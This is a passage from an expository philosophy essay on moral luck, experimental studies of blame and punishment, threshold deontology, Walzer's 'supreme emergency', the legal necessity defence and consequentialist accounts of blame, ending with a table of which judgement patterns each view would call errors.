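or about five weeks. A driver who took a 5% risk would face an expected sentence of six months. On average, then, punishments would match the risks people took, and no court would have to measure those risks. Whether this is fair depends on whether equal chances of prison are as good as equal time in prison. Most of us would object if a judge rolled dice to decide which of two equally guilty drivers to lock up, and it isn't obvious why we should object less when the dice are a child's movements.

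### Have experiments dissolved the puzzle?

Kneer and Machery think that philosophers have misjudged what people believe. When participants could compare the two mothers, few blamed the one whose son drowned more than the lucky one. If hardly anyone thinks that luck affects blame, people's beliefs don't conflict with the Control Principle. Kneer and Machery liken the harsher judgements people make about a single case to misreading "The old man the boat", which looks ungrammatical until the reader notices that "man" is the verb.

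Their results do weaken one argument for moral luck. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, argues that people who cause harm must be more blameworthy, since that best explains why we resent them more and feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. But if we resent them more because we overestimate the risk they took, our resentment is poor evidence that they are more blameworthy.

But Nagel did not claim that people would defend moral luck on reflection. The article quotes Adam Smith, who observed in the eighteenth century that we all accept in the abstract that consequences shouldn't affect our judgements, but let them do so in almost every particular case. People who rate the two mothers alike in an experiment, but would condemn only the first if they heard about her on the news, behave as Smith described. The puzzle may therefore be a conflict between what people say on reflection and how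 they blame, resent and forgive. A questionnaire that presents both cases together mostly measures the reflective answer. The comparison with a misread sentence assumes that this answer is correct, which defenders of moral luck dispute.

*Doors, keys, and moral luck* makes the related point that the problem concerns all our moral responses, not only blameworthiness. Many of Kneer and Machery's participants punished the mothers differently even when they could compare them. The researchers reply that this isn't puzzling, because punishment can reasonably depend on deterrence and other social aims. But they had asked how much punishment each mother *deserved*, and if one mother's bad luck gives the state a reason to make an example of her, it doesn't follow that she deserves it.

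A majority could also be wrong. Hartman deliberately avoids relying on the intuition that the driver who kills is more blameworthy, so the argument from the three assassins wouldn't fail just because few people shared it. The experiments also tested only luck in results, so they don't settle what the camp officer's counterpart in Argentina deserves.

### What a bad outcome can reveal

Philosophers who deny that results matter in themselves can still use them as evidence. We rarely know how determined a would-be murderer was, but one who succeeds is more likely to have had a serious plan than one who fails. In the earlier example of drivers glancing at their phones, a collision is likewise some evidence that the driver was taking a large risk.

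Kneer and Machery point out that in ethics and criminal law, negligence normally depends on the risk beforehand. Learning about the accident might justify a higher estimate of the risk without justifying the conclusion that the driver was more negligent.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the accident reveals. Suppose the judge has never seen the junction, and the collision suggests that a tall hedge hid the cycle path. The driver could see the hedge and should have slowed down, so the collision is evidence that the driver was negligent. If the collision instead suggests that a fault had turned the lights green in both directions, it still raises the judge's estimate of the risk, but the driver couldn't have known about the fault. An outcome is evidence of negligence only if it helps us work out what a careful person would have noticed at the time.

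People seem to draw a similar distinction when they assign blame. In their first flood experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń asked 169 people how likely the flood had been "from an objective point of view" and whether the farmer had had good reasons to believe there would be no flood. Their analysis suggested that the flood increased blame partly by making her reasons seem worse, while the objective likelihood played no significant part. The flood increased punishment partly by making a flood seem objectively more likely, while her reasons played no significant part. When people assigned blame, they were apparently asking the right question, whether she had good reasons for her belief, although knowing about the flood may still have distorted their answers.

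Outcomes are less useful as evidence of carelessness when we have better evidence. A court that has examined the junction and the driver's phone records learns little more from the cyclist's death about how careful the driver was. Treating outcomes as evidence can therefore justify a harsher first impression of an unlucky driver, but not blaming that driver more than a luckier one once we know that both were equally careless.

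### Rules that give way

The harm someone is trying to prevent raises a different question, because the person can take it into account before acting. Even someone who rejects moral luck can think the driver has a better reason to run a red light for a passenger who is bleeding to death than for one with a sprained wrist. The difficult cases are those in which preventing a harm requires doing something normally forbidden.

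Deontologists believe that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would have the best results. Absolutists never allow exceptions, which looks fanatical if the alternative is a million deaths. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes a more moderate view, on which we may not kill one innocent person to save two or three, but may, or even must, once enough lives are at stake. Moore, who defends this threshold deontology, compares the rule to a dam. The good that would come from breaking the rule builds up like water and makes no difference until it spills over the top.

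Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary, since nothing seems to explain why we may kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save 999. Critics also find it strange that putting another person in danger could make a killing permissible. If 999 people were in danger, we would not be allowed to kill anyone to save them. But if we dragged one more person into danger, we would reach the threshold and be allowed to kill somebody else to save all 1,000.

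*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) replies that the same principle applies on both sides of the threshold: the more stringent obligation wins. Suppose the duty not to kill is as strong as the duty to save 1,000 people. It is then slightly stronger than the duty to save 999 and slightly weaker than the duty to save 1,001. The life that makes the difference matters no more than any other. The image of a dam is therefore a little misleading, because the lives at stake count from the start, even when the duty not to kill outweighs them.

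This reply explains why there should be a threshold, but not why it should be 1,000 instead of 50. Surveys wouldn't settle the number, since people in the experiments by Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues disagreed even about killing one person to save a hundred. Perhaps there is no exact number, just as no exact number of hairs makes a beard. That would leave some cases unclear without making the clear ones arbitrary. Spector argues in *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology* that judges also rely on thresholds and balancing when they ask whether a restriction of rights is proportionate, and that they can do so while still giving rights great importance.

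Deontologists who weigh duties against lives still differ from consequentialists who think that killing is very bad. Suppose five people are each about to commit a murder, and you can stop them only by murdering a sixth person. Someone who only wanted to minimise murders would tell you to do it, because five murders are worse than one, however bad each one is. A threshold deontologist can tell you not to, because the rule against murder limits what *you* may do and doesn't require you to minimise the number of murders.

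### Emergencies in war and in court

The political philosopher Michael Walzer applied a similar idea to war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Soldiers may not normally attack civilians on purpose. Walzer allows an exception in a "supreme emergency" (Winston Churchill's phrase), when a danger is both imminent and of an extreme kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. He thinks Britain's bombing of German cities could have met both conditions early in the Second World War, when Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had few other ways to fight back, but not later, when most of the bombing took place.

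Walzer also holds that leaders who break the rule in a supreme emergency are still guilty of killing innocent people, even if they had to do it. This is close to an override, since the emergency changes the judgement of the act without clearing the agent.

Criminal courts sometimes accept a more modest exception called necessity. Defendants who plead necessity admit that they did something normally illegal, but argue that it prevented a greater harm. Necessity is a justification, which means the act was right in the circumstances, whereas an excuse such as insanity means the act was wrong but the person is not to blame.

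To use the defence under the Model Penal Code, defendants must have believed that the act was necessary, and the harm they were trying to avoid must be greater than the harm that the law they broke aims to prevent. A driver who mistook a dramatic nosebleed for a fatal injury could therefore still use the defence. But if a reasonable person would have recognised the nosebleed, the defence is not available against charges that require only negligence. Many states also deny it to people who created the emergency through their own fault. This suggests one possible answer to the puzzle about dragging an extra person into danger, which is that people can't justify a killing by pointing to a danger they created for that purpose.

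Courts have been reluctant to accept necessity as a defence to killing. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murdering a cabin boy, whom they had eaten after nearly three weeks adrift. The judges ruled that the emergency did not justify the killing and sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. Treating the emergency as a reason to reduce the punishment but not as a justification for the act is roughly the reverse of Walzer's position.

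The Model Penal Code doesn't require the danger to be imminent, although many state laws do. In the snowbound village with a locked pharmacy, a strict imminence requirement would protect someone who broke in for a patient with hours to live, but not someone who did so for a patient certain to die in ten days. That difference seems hard to justify if waiting wouldn't help either patient. Imminence is usually a useful test because distant threats are less certain and leave more time to find alternatives. When a distant threat is certain and the extra time wouldn't help, urgency doesn't seem to add anything to severity.

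### Judging the act and judging the blame

Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best results, so they need no threshold. On their view, it is right to kill one person to save two, other things being equal. They disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual results or by the results the agent could have expected. If a driver runs a red light for a passenger with a nosebleed and kills a cyclist, a consequentialist who goes by actual results must say the driver acted wrongly, however reasonable the decision was.

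Whether to blame the driver is a further question, because blaming is itself an act with consequences. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that we should praise people when doing so is useful. By the same reasoning, a consequentialist might think the driver acted wrongly but that blame would only discourage people from helping in real emergencies. Henning Jensen gives a consequentialist reason to treat two equally negligent drivers differently when only one causes harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jensen argues that fully blaming everyone who took a small risk would demand so much care that people could hardly function, but that holding people responsible for harm they do cause helps them restore their integrity.

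The usual objection is that blame could then be useful when nobody has done anything wrong. If punishing a careful driver made others drive more slowly, a consequentialist would have some reason to do it. Some consequentialists avoid this by judging rules or character traits by their results and judging acts by those rules or traits, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes. A rule against punishing careful people would probably do more good than punishing them whenever it seemed useful. A rule against killing that allows exceptions only in obvious catastrophes might likewise do more good than allowing killing whenever it seemed useful, and in practice it would look a lot like threshold deontology.

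### Which patterns are mistakes?

Whether a pattern in people's judgements is an error depends on which of these views is right.

| What people do | Who would endorse it | Who would call it an error |
|---|---|---|
| Blame a careless agent more for a worse result, after reading one case | Those who accept moral luck | Those who reject it, unless the result reveals how careless the agent was |
| Blame two equally careless agents equally, after comparing them | Those who reject moral luck | Those who accept it |
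| Punish the unlucky one more, even after comparing them | Those who accept moral luck, and consequentialists if it does good | Those who think that punishment should match fault |
| Punish someone who took every care | Consequentialists, if it does enough good | Almost everyone else |
| Accept killing one to save a hundred, but not 99 to save a hundred | Threshold deontologists | Absolutists, and most consequentialists |
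| Approve of a sacrifice but think less of the person who makes it | Walzer, and consequentialists who judge character separately | Those who think that a justified act reflects well on the agent |

A pattern of judgements can also fit one version of a view and not another. In experiments by Ryazanov and colleagues, the ratio of lives saved to lives ended mattered more than the absolute numbers. That makes sense if the threshold for justified killing is a ratio. If the threshold is a fixed number of lives saved, saving two hundred might justify killing when saving two would not, even at the same ratio.

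In Cushman's burned-hand experiments, the outcome affected judgements of wrongness less than judgements of blame and punishment. This should especially surprise consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results. On their view, the burn bears directly on whether the act was wrong, but it affects blame and punishment only if it changes how much good blaming or punishing would do.

Other patterns are hard to defend on any of these views. The comedian Louis CK doesn't come to deserve more punishment when the person judging him has just read about Harvey Weinstein, and an excuse isn't made worse by coming from a political opponent. People who treat outcomes as evidence should also reject some of the harshness towards unlucky agents, since one flood can't justify just any estimate of the risk that people make after it.
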